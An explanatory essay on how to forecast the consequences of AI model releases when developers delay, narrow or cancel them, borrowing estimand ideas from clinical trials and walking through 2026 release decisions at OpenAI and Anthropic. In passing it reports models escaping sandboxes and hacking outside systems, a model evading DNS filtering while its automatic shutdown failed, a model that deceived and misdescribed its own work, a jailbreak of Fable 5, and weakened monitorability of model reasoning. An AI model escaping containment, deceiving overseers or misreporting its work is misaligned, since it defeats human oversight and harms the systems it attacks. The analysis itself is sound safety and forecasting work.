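# Forecasting AI deployment outcomes when developers change their plans midway

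## Why a plan that can change is hard to forecast

A deployment plan is an AI developer's intention about who will get a new model, when, and with which safeguards. Forecasters rely on this plan when they estimate how likely the release is to have some consequence, such as a large cyberattack in which the attackers used the model. Evaluators rely on it when they test the model for dangerous abilities, usually in roughly the form the developer means to ship. A plan change is any alteration the developer makes after early results arrive, such as delaying the release, letting in fewer users, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In November Anthropic delayed a release by six weeks, possibly longer (Johnson,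 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A forecast about the consequences of either release on its original date and terms is hard to mark right or wrong, because that release did not take place.

### An invented case

Suppose that in March a developer announces that a new model will go to all its subscribers on 1 June. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of a serious incident by 1 December, six months after the planned release. In May a safety test goes badly, so the developer drops the broad release and gives the model only to a few hundred organisations it has vetted. No serious incident occurs by 1 December. It is hard to judge the forecast by this outcome, because the planned release never happened.

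One half-year without the event cannot show whether the 20% forecast was right, since events with a 20% chance fail to happen four times out of five. Even a hundred such cases could not show this unless someone had specified what the 20% was a probability of. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a doctor estimates a patient's risk today and the patient starts a treatment next month that changes the risk. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four things that "the patient's risk" might mean in this situation. Each has a counterpart in the invented case.

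| What the probability refers to | Medical example | What happened in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| An incident by 1 December, whatever the developer does | A heart attack or stroke within ten years, though some patients will start taking statins | No incident |
| An incident or a retreat from the plan, whichever comes first | Cardiovascular death, a heart attack, or a procedure to reopen the arteries | The retreat came in May, so this counts as "yes" |
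| An incident before any retreat from the plan | Death while on the waiting list for a liver transplant | No incident |
| An incident if the developer had kept to the plan | A natural pregnancy if the couple never had IVF | Nobody knows |

The forecaster most likely meant the first row or the last. If it was the first, the forecast was about what would actually happen, and 20% looks a little high in hindsight. If it was the last, the forecast was about a release that never occurred, so the quiet six months are almost no evidence for or against it.

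The nearest thing to the last row that a forecaster can publish and have scored is a conditional forecast, a probability for one event given that some other event happens. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), an announcement from a public forecasting site, gives an example: users put the chance that the company Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion in value at 56% if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. The site scores only the branch whose condition comes true. Had our forecaster written "20%, if the model goes to all subscribers on 1 June", the forecast would simply have gone unscored. (A conditional forecast still differs from the last row of the table, because a developer that does go ahead has usually seen something reassuring first.)

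### From early result to changed plan

A plan that can change is hard to forecast because the plan and its early results form a loop. Before a developer has finished carrying out its plan, it gets an early result, such as a test score, an incident, or complaints from the first users. It decides how to respond by following a decision rule, which may be written down or may only be a habit, and either changes the plan or keeps it. The developer then acts on that plan, and this leads to the outcome that the forecast was about. That outcome can serve as the early result for another round. In the invented case, the developer may well think again about its ordinary subscribers after six quiet months with its vetted organisations, though that experience with a few hundred vetted users is weak evidence about what millions of unvetted users would do.

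The loop complicates forecasting because a bad early result makes an incident more likely if the release goes ahead, but also makes the release less likely.

Some developers release a system in stages, giving access to successively larger groups and deciding after each one whether to continue. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safety measures for general-purpose AI, describes a common form in which a small, selected set of businesses gets access first, through a service that the developer hosts. If a problem appears, the developer can update the system or shut it down with little disruption. In an early example, OpenAI staged the 2019 release of its language model GPT-2 by model size rather than by group. It released four sizes one after another, and explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019)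 that it would use findings from the smaller ones to decide what to do with the larger ones.

A developer does not always keep control of a staged release. Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to release the weights (the numbers that let anybody run the model) later. The weights leaked after 12 days. Even a forecaster who had carefully modelled Stability AI's decision would have missed the leak.

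A change of plan affects the work of evaluators and forecasters differently, even when one person does both jobs. An evaluator supplies evidence about a system, and that evidence is often the early result itself. In the invented case, a bad result on an evaluator's test set off the whole sequence. Evaluators may also be very close to the decision. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given the outside evaluators METR and SecureBio "employee-like access" to its models. A forecaster supplies probabilities for events, typically from outside the company, although a published forecast can also influence a developer. After a plan change, the evaluator's finding remains true of the version tested, but it may not carry over to a version with new safeguards or different users. The forecaster's probability may be for an event that can no longer happen.

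### Where the uncertainty comes from

In March the forecaster was unsure what the model could do, what the developer would do once it found out, and what would then happen in the world. What happened in the world would depend partly on whether anyone with bad intentions tried to use the model, whether defenders noticed, and a fair amount of luck.

Only the middle item, the developer's response to a bad test, is a choice, and the developer makes it rather than the forecaster. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, observe that the same factor can be a decision for one party and an uncertainty for another. In their example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decides on a vaccination recommendation that a hospital has to guess at. More testing helps the forecaster judge what the model can do, but predicting the developer's response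 requires other evidence, such as the developer's written policies and past conduct.

Climate scientists divide up their uncertainty in a similar way. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) compared 15 climate models under three paths of future emissions, and separated the uncertainty that came from the climate's response, from human emissions, and from natural fluctuation. Natural fluctuation accounted for 40–60% of the total uncertainty in temperature over the next decade in most regions. Human choices made very little difference for about thirty years, because emissions affect temperature with a delay.

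Anyone forecasting an AI release has no such grace period, because what the developer decides in May changes who has the model on 1 June. A more troublesome difference is that emissions in those climate runs followed set paths whatever the simulated climate did, whereas a developer chooses after seeing the test results. The forecaster therefore cannot use one probability that the developer will hold back for every case. That probability has to be high where the test goes badly and low where it goes well, so it depends on the test result, which the forecaster was already unsure of.

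### Fixed plans and decision rules

In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins distinguish fixed treatment strategies from dynamic ones, which depend on how the patient's condition changes. In their example, doctors follow patients with HIV for five years and decide every month whether to give a drug. "Always treat" and "treat every other month" are fixed strategies because they settle every month's treatment at the start. A dynamic strategy is to start the drug only once the patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, drops, and to continue it from then on. This strategy is completely specified, even though nobody can say in advance which months a particular patient will get the drug. Hernán and Robins add that the effect of a treatment that can vary over time has no definite meaning until one has named the strategies being compared.

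The same goes for the consequences of a release. A plan to release a model to all subscribers on 1 June, whatever the result of the May test, is fixed. If the developer will instead limit the release to vetted organisations unless the test goes well, it is following a decision rule.

Some made-up numbers show how much hangs on this. Say that in March the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the test will go badly. After a bad test, a broad release would carry a 50% chance of a serious incident; after a good one, 10%. Then the chance of an incident under the fixed plan is

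0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20,

which is the original forecast. Now suppose the developer follows the decision rule, and that release to vetted organisations after a bad test carries a 4% chance of an incident. The result is

0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.085.

The two lines make the same assumptions about the model and the outside world. They differ only in what they assume about the developer, and that difference lowers the forecast from 20% to 8.5%. The calculation follows Runge and colleagues' recommendation to epidemiologists, which is to put a probability on each scenario and so turn a set of projections about what would happen into a forecast of what will. After the bad test in May, the fixed-plan forecast rises from 20% to 50% while the decision-rule forecast falls from 8.5% to 4%, so two forecasters who disagree only about the developer would revise in opposite directions.

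The 8.5% is low because the forecaster expects the developer to hold back, so the developer should not take it as a sign that it can do without the rule. The same mistake can happen in medicine. QRISK3, a calculator for the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, came from data on people who were not taking statins at the start, some of whom began taking them later. Its risks are therefore lower than those of people who never get treatment, and van Geloven and colleagues warn that a doctor who misses this may treat too few patients. Of their four readings of a predicted risk, only the untreated risk can guide the decision whether to treat. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* raises the same problem for a widely used score for hospital patients with COVID-19, which gives the risk of death under the treatments in use when researchers built it,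 including intensive care for some patients.

Changing a plan midway isn't necessarily a sign of poor planning. According to *Causal Inference*, the best strategy for giving a drug will almost always be dynamic, because doctors have to stop if the drug turns out to be toxic. Similarly, a developer that promised to ignore its own tests would be easier to forecast, but worse for the people its systems affect.

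### Foreseen and improvised changes

The forecaster could arrive at the 8.5% figure only by knowing the rule. Developers often have no written rule, or have one that doesn't cover the situation they face, so they improvise.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a group of teams that projected the epidemic months ahead, provides some evidence on how long assumptions last when forecasters haven't allowed for a surprise. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, examined the hub's 14 published rounds. In seven of them, changes in the dominant variant led to major departures from the assumptions, and the unanticipated variants emerged 22 weeks into the projection on average. Another round was never published because the Omicron variant made it out of date. Howerton and colleagues therefore distinguished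 errors that arose because a scenario did not come about from errors the model would have made even if it had. Later rounds included scenarios in which a variant escaped immunity, and their assumptions held up throughout. The comparison with AI deployment is limited because a developer, unlike a virus, can change its plans in response to test results. Still, the improvement came from including the possible change in the scenarios beforehand, which a forecaster of AI releases can also do.

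Two practices from outside AI deal directly with decisions that depend on later events. One is the adaptive trial, a clinical trial whose investigators may change its course partway, but only in ways they fixed before it started. They might test two doses of a drug, look at the accumulating data halfway through (an interim analysis) and continue with the better dose. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration, limits the term to "prospectively planned modifications", which excludes an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after unexpected results. The draft still allows for departures from the planned rule. Suppose the investigators meant to choose the dose on effectiveness alone, but then find that both doses work equally well and that the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. For cases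 like this, the draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid when investigators depart from the rule. A staged release with written conditions resembles such a trial, so its forecaster needs to know the rule and estimate how likely the developer is to depart from it.

The other practice is the wargame, an exercise in which people play the parties to a situation and their decisions shape what happens next. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts the players' decisions at the centre of its definition, and NATO's handbook adds friction, introduced by the game's mechanics, and feedback to the players on the results of their decisions. Wargames are useful where no rule exists to consult. The US Army War College's handbook (2015) notes that a game often cannot go on until the players make decisions nobody had anticipated. If people playing the developer respond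 to the bad May test by selling access to a single government, instead of releasing or restricting the model, the forecaster has a third branch to add to the calculation, but the game does not show how probable that branch is in real life.

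## How developers changed their release plans in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened and loosened their release plans, sometimes reversing course within days. By contrast, OpenAI only loosened restrictions during its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. It withheld the larger versions in February because it feared that people would use them to produce misleading text in bulk. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

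The developer in the invented case was certain to hold back after a bad test. To make a more realistic assumption, a forecaster can start with what these two companies had planned, why they reconsidered, and who made the decision.

### OpenAI's Astra models

In July 2026, OpenAI was already holding back a model trained for long-running tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model failed in a small internal trial in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that other models had escaped from their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) during testing and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

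Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had no part in that break-in. OpenAI was preparing it for release but had not announced a date. On 6 August, after several days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its own scale. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).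 The decision was therefore the company's own. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the Critical level, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company described the two-week pause in the past tense, so a forecaster who relied on its announcements would have learned of it only after it ended.

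The trigger for this pause is unclear. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's test results. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its training systems. The break-in seems to be the better explanation for the pause, though Astra's results probably contributed.

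OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. The evidence about the model's capabilities had become more worrying since early August, but OpenAI was closer to a release because it judged that its new safeguards reduced the risk enough. These included training Astra to refuse more harmful requests and adding monitors that could stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI also narrowed the release plan so that a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities first, and other defenders would follow through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. A forecaster who had taken the Critical rating as a sign that OpenAI would not release Astra would have been wrong within two days.

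OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a limited set of organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow "in the coming days". The launch version refused advanced tasks such as writing a working demonstration of an attack. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it planned to loosen those restrictions for defenders in the following weeks.

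Less than three weeks later the company paused again. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had checked its fixes and tried to break them in further tests. It also gave up on training that model and planned a new run. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Later that month, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company described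 the offline environments it had built for training and evaluation.

During this pause OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. In tests the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its own work inaccurately, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but did not keep well enough to what users had authorised. The company chose to focus on making its next models safer.

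Journalists disagreed about what to call OpenAI's September decision on GPT-6.1. In their headlines, Stanciuc called it a cancellation and Beaumont called it a delay, while Ray (2026) used "shelves", which could mean either, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). The September decision was therefore a cancellation for anyone forecasting whether GPT-6.1 would ship, but a delay of perhaps a month for anyone forecasting when ChatGPT users would next get a better Astra model.

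### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Anthropic began with a narrow release and widened it. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to about 50 selected partners, who would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. The company had not published an earlier plan for the model, so the release is best compared with its usual practice of selling its models to everyone. Anthropic departed from that practice because of its test results. When asked to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, its previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Willison's (2026) *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* quotes the company's plan not to make Mythos Preview generally available and to try out new safeguards on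 a less dangerous model first.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, if they met its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives that experience as one reason for the expansion and predicts that many other companies will have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The company wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

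On 9 June, one week after the 2 June statement, Anthropic released a Mythos-level model, Fable 5, to the general public. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but it passed certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that the company first tested it internally and had outsiders attack it. Vetted users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed. A forecaster who took the 2 June statement at face value would have given a general release that month a very low probability. But outside testers must have been working on Fable's safeguards around that time, because Anthropic later said that they and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on them in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic did keep to the letter of its April plan, because it never put Mythos Preview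 on general sale.

The public release lasted three days. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

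As far as Anthropic could tell, the government's directive was prompted by a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a product. Because the company would have kept Fable 5 on sale, a forecaster who relied on its decision rule would have been wrong, even with perfect knowledge of that rule.

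Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that Mythos 5 returned for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Anthropic kept the two-track arrangement for version 5.1 and for version 5.2, which it released in November. Fable is available to the public, and vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. The six-week delay that Johnson reported that month concerned a later model. Customers can also restrict access. The Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

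### Bad results that changed little

Companies announce pauses, but they have little reason to say that they considered one and carried on. Anthropic is a partial exception. In August it disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI had paused training that month after a similar incident. Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic also pointed to a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as the measures in it held.

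OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra even though its written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that asked the model to evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious and made it a research priority. Later that month, it dropped GPT-6.1 over problems with honesty and staying within bounds. OpenAI may treat misbehaviour as grounds for stopping a release and weaker monitoring as something to work on afterwards, but two cases can't establish that. The company had also reported large improvements in Astra's behaviour, which may have outweighed the monitoring result.

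There is much less evidence about developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, as reported in *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), Meta disclosed in early August that a model in development had reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and hacked a third party's system. About a month later, in the same week as OpenAI's launch, Meta and Google both announced updates to their leading models. Without a published plan to compare with Meta's update, outsiders cannot tell whether the company delayed or changed it because of the incident. No reversal comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic is documented at Google or xAI, but this does not show that they follow their plans more closely.

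### Sorting the changes

The two chronologies contain twelve changes. The table lists one type and one main trigger for each, although several had multiple types and triggers.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Type | Main trigger | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview limited to about 50 partners | Narrower access | Test result | Anthropic |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations admitted | Wider access | First users' experience | Anthropic |
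| 9 June | Fable 5 opened to the public | Wider access | Test result | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off | Withdrawal | Government order | US government, then Anthropic |
| 1 July | Both models restored | Wider access | Government approval | US government, then Anthropic |
| By 20 July | Internal access to a long-running model paused | Withdrawal | Incident | OpenAI |
| Disclosed 18 August | Two-week training pause, with the largest run held longer | Delay | Incident | OpenAI |
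| 7 August | Astra's development and release slowed | Delay | Test result | OpenAI |
| 1 September | Astra's advanced cyber functions limited to testers | Narrower access | Test result | OpenAI |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation paused until 1 October | Delay | Incident | OpenAI |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra dropped | Cancellation | Test result | OpenAI |
| November | Next Anthropic model put back six weeks | Delay | Security, details unclear | Anthropic |

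New safeguards are not listed as a separate type of change because they always accompanied another change. They were part of at least six of the twelve changes, including the opening of Fable 5 and all three delays at OpenAI. A forecaster who predicts a delay should therefore usually predict that the model will also be released in a different form.

Competition is missing from the list of triggers, probably because companies seldom say that they hurried because of a rival. It does appear in Anthropic's reasoning for withdrawing, in February, an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. In August, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Rule changes like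 these are also plan changes, but each one affects every later model, so counting them alongside a two-week pause would be misleading.

Counting by trigger gives these rough frequencies.

| Main trigger | Share of changes | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | 5 of 12 | Two cases of narrower access, one delay, one cancellation, one case of wider access |
| Incident | 3 of 12 | Two delays and one withdrawal, all affecting training or internal use |
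| Government decision | 2 of 12 | One withdrawal and its reversal |
| First users' experience | 1 of 12 | Wider access |
| Unclear | 1 of 12 | One delay |
| Competition | 0 of 12 | None openly attributed to it |

OpenAI changed how it trained and used models internally in response to incidents, and changed what customers got in response to test results. These categories overlap somewhat, since a training pause can delay a later release. Still, someone forecasting harm from a public release in the next few months should probably give more weight to a bad pre-release test than to an alarming story about a model under development.

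Most of the interruptions were also short. The four with known lengths that had ended by early December lasted 11 days, two weeks, 19 days and 27 days. A 27-day delay would remove about 15% of the six months in the invented case. Narrower access and stronger safeguards can matter more than the delay because they last as long as the developer keeps them.

### How much the frequencies can bear

These counts don't give a reliable estimate of the chance that a given release plan will change. The two chronologies cover eight releases, counting Fable and Mythos models with the same version number as one. Five went through a publicly known change: Mythos Preview, version 5, the model Anthropic delayed in November, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1. A standard 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 8, or 63%, runs from about 31% to 86%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the releases are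 independent and weren't chosen for being eventful. Anthropic also released Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in 2026. If the plans for all four held, the share falls to 5 out of 12, or 42%.

The chance that a developer retreats after a bad early result is more useful for the invented case, and even harder to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pull back in some way after six such results: the Mythos Preview tests, the long-running model's failures, the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's cyber tests, the September escape and GPT-6.1's tests. They chose to carry on after three, namely the break-ins by Anthropic's models, Astra's weaker monitoring results and the Fable jailbreak, where the government overruled the company. Suppose, then, that the invented developer holds back after a bad test two times in three, rather than always. The chance of a serious incident becomes

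0.25 × (2/3 × 0.04 + 1/3 × 0.50) + 0.75 × 0.10 ≈ 0.12,

compared with 8.5% when it always holds back. The true share of retreats is likely to be lower than two in three, since decisions to carry on mostly go unreported. On the other hand, developers presumably carry on when the bad result is a mild one, and in that case a 50% chance of an incident is too high for the cases in which they do.

Some of the twelve changes also share causes, so they amount to about seven separate episodes, at two companies, in eight months. The export-control withdrawal and the return are one episode. The three changes around Astra between the summer pause and 1 September all followed from the break-in and a single jump in cyber capability, and the widening of Mythos in June followed from its restriction in April. Almost all the episodes involved cyber capability or models exceeding their instructions. The list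 contains no case of a developer reacting to a bad result about biological weapons or harm to users' mental health, for example, so a forecaster facing one of those has very little evidence to use.

Forecasters have the most trouble correcting for plans that developers never announce. OpenAI published no release date for Astra before August, and on 1 September it still declined to give one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Outsiders therefore know that the company delayed the model, but not by how long. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1, and the company later confirmed it. If OpenAI had made that decision a few months earlier, before anyone outside expected the model, the public might never have learned of it.

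## Writing forecast questions that survive a change of plan

In the invented case, the forecaster put the chance of a serious incident at 20% without writing down how the forecast should count if the developer retreated. Drug regulators expect the people who design a trial to settle the equivalent point before it starts. Their guidance is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1). (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, which also drafted the guideline on adaptive trials.)

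An estimand is the exact quantity that investigators want to estimate. Defining it means accounting for intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect either how to interpret the outcome or whether an outcome exists. ICH gives the example of two patients who start on the same drug and end with the same measurement, although one of them also took another medicine along the way. Their measurements don't provide the same information about the drug. Likewise, six months without incident are weaker evidence of a model's safety after its developer restricts it to vetted organisations than after a release to all subscribers.

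ICH does not treat intercurrent events, such as a patient stopping or switching drugs, as flaws in a trial, because they also happen in ordinary care. It separates them from missing data, such as the outcome of a patient who was still being followed when the trial ended. A plan change is an intercurrent event, so whoever writes a forecast question has to state in the question how to count it. If a leaderboard meant to settle the question shuts down, that is missing data, and the question needs a fallback.

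### Five ways to count a plan change

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and the table shows each as a question about the invented June release. The first four match van Geloven and colleagues' four readings of a patient's risk. The probabilities come from the same made-up numbers as before, with a developer that holds back after a bad test two-thirds of the time.

| Strategy | Question about the release | Chance, as of March | Can observation settle it? |
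|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Will there be a serious incident by 1 December, whatever the developer does? | 12.3% | Yes |
| Hypothetical | Would there be one if the developer released to all subscribers whatever the test result? | 20% | Only if the developer goes ahead |
| Composite | Will there be a serious incident or a retreat from the plan? | 28.3% | Yes |
| While on treatment | Will there be a serious incident before any retreat? | 11.7% | Yes |
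| Principal stratum | Will there be one, among models whose developers would keep to the plan after either test result? | 20% | Only after a bad test |

Investigators who use the treatment policy strategy use the measured outcome whether or not the event occurred. A forecast written this way suits people who are affected by the outcome in either case, such as an insurer or a hospital's security team. It fails when the event leaves nothing to measure. ICH's example is death, and the equivalent for a release is cancellation. Nobody could settle a forecast of how often GPT-6.1's customers would catch it misdescribing its own work, because it never had any customers.

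Under a hypothetical strategy, the question is about what would have happened if the developer had not changed its plan. The forecast can help the developer's managers decide whether to go ahead, and help critics judge the original plan. The question writer has to describe the scenario, because several are possible. "If the developer had kept to its plan" could mean that it released the model despite the bad test, with a 50% chance of an incident, or that the test had gone well, with a 10% chance. Checking the forecast only against releases that went ahead would be misleading, because most of those follow a good test and only 14% would be followed by an incident.

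A composite strategy counts the event as part of the outcome, as when investigators count a patient who stops a drug because of its side effects as a treatment failure. This suits a customer who is building a product on the promised release and loses out if the developer retreats for any reason. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a developer that always held back after a bad test would have a 32.5% chance of a "yes", compared with 20% for one that never did.

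The while-on-treatment strategy covers the period up to the event. For example, investigators might measure how well a drug relieves terminally ill patients' symptoms for as long as they live. For a model release, the strategy suits an evaluator who tested one version and wants to know how that version did in use. But the period can be very short. Fable 5's first public release lasted three days, so the absence of an incident in that time means little. The question's author can ask for a rate, such as incidents per month on sale, or set a minimum period.

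The principal stratum strategy restricts the question to a particular group of patients. In a vaccine trial, these might be the people who would catch the infection with or without the vaccine, so that investigators can compare how ill they become. For a model release, the two possible test results can take the place of vaccine and no vaccine, and the group is then the models whose developers would keep to the plan after either result. A regulator considering a rule for developers that ignore their own tests might be interested in this group. But after a good result nobody finds out what the developer would have done after a bad one, so it is usually impossible to tell which models belong to the group. The 20% also assumes that these developers' models are about as dangerous as everyone else's.

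A question writer can use different strategies for different events. ICH lets investigators distinguish events by reason, size and timing, and does not expect them to account for a single missed dose that would not affect their interpretation of the result. In a question about GPT-6 Astra, the writer might similarly ignore a delay of under two weeks and treat a government order differently from the company's own decision.

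It is also best to write the different versions at the start. Under the draft guideline that FDA published, investigators who plan to choose between estimands partway through an adaptive trial are to specify every candidate beforehand. A forecaster who waits until after a retreat to explain what the 20% meant will be tempted to pick the interpretation that makes the forecast look most accurate.

### How the Mythos questions settled

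Suppose someone had asked in April, "Will Mythos Preview be generally available by 30 June 2026?" This question is invented, but people traded on very similar real ones. Read literally, it resolves No, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. But on 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which it introduced as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". A forecaster who answered Yes because they correctly expected the public to get a model of this kind by the end of June would have lost.

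The author could have avoided this by deciding who the forecast was for. Here are three ways to rewrite it.

| Rewritten question | Answer | Who would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| By 30 June, will the general public have had access to any model that Anthropic calls Mythos-class, whatever its name and safeguards? | Yes, on 9 June | A rival developer watching how fast such models reach the market |
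| By 30 June, will the general public have had access to such a model for the hacking tasks that the April partners could give it, without having to defeat any safeguards? | No | A security team preparing for attackers |
| At noon in Washington on 30 June, will the general public have access to any Mythos-class model? | No | A business that wants to rely on the model from July |

The two No answers have different causes. Fable 5's safeguards kept the hacking abilities from the public. At noon on 30 June, Fable 5 was still offline because of the government's directive. The US Department of Commerce lifted its controls that day and Anthropic restored access the next, according to a notice for Claude that Willison (2026) posted in August. Setting the date a day or two later would have changed that answer.

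Traders ran into the naming problem on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on events. The contract asked whether Anthropic would release "a model called Mythos" to the public outside a closed beta. In June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public under a different name. *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) reports that the version of the contract with a 1 July deadline settled No. On the copy of the contract in Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, traders put the chance of a release by the end of the year at 90% shortly before the June launch. By 12 August, the last trade was at 17%.

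Traders on Polymarket, another betting site, reached the opposite answer. Polymarket's *Will a Claude Mythos model be released by June 15, 2026?* (2026) accepted a model with "Claude Mythos" in its name, or one that Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed to be the model in a leak that March. After Fable 5 came out, the price of Yes went to 100%. The wording left some room for doubt, since Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched separately from Mythos Preview. A companion question, Polymarket's *Will Claude Mythos be released on June 10?* (2026), was much clearer because its rules also accepted anything Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class".

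Polymarket seems to have treated the two names as interchangeable after that. A question about how the "next Claude Mythos" would score on a public leaderboard resolved Yes within days, presumably on Fable 5's score (archived in Orrery's *Will next Claude Mythos debut on the Text Arena Leaderboard at 1480+?*). When the model went offline, Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by* (2026) said it was "also known as" Claude Mythos. Someone who relied on that description when betting on Kalshi would have lost money.

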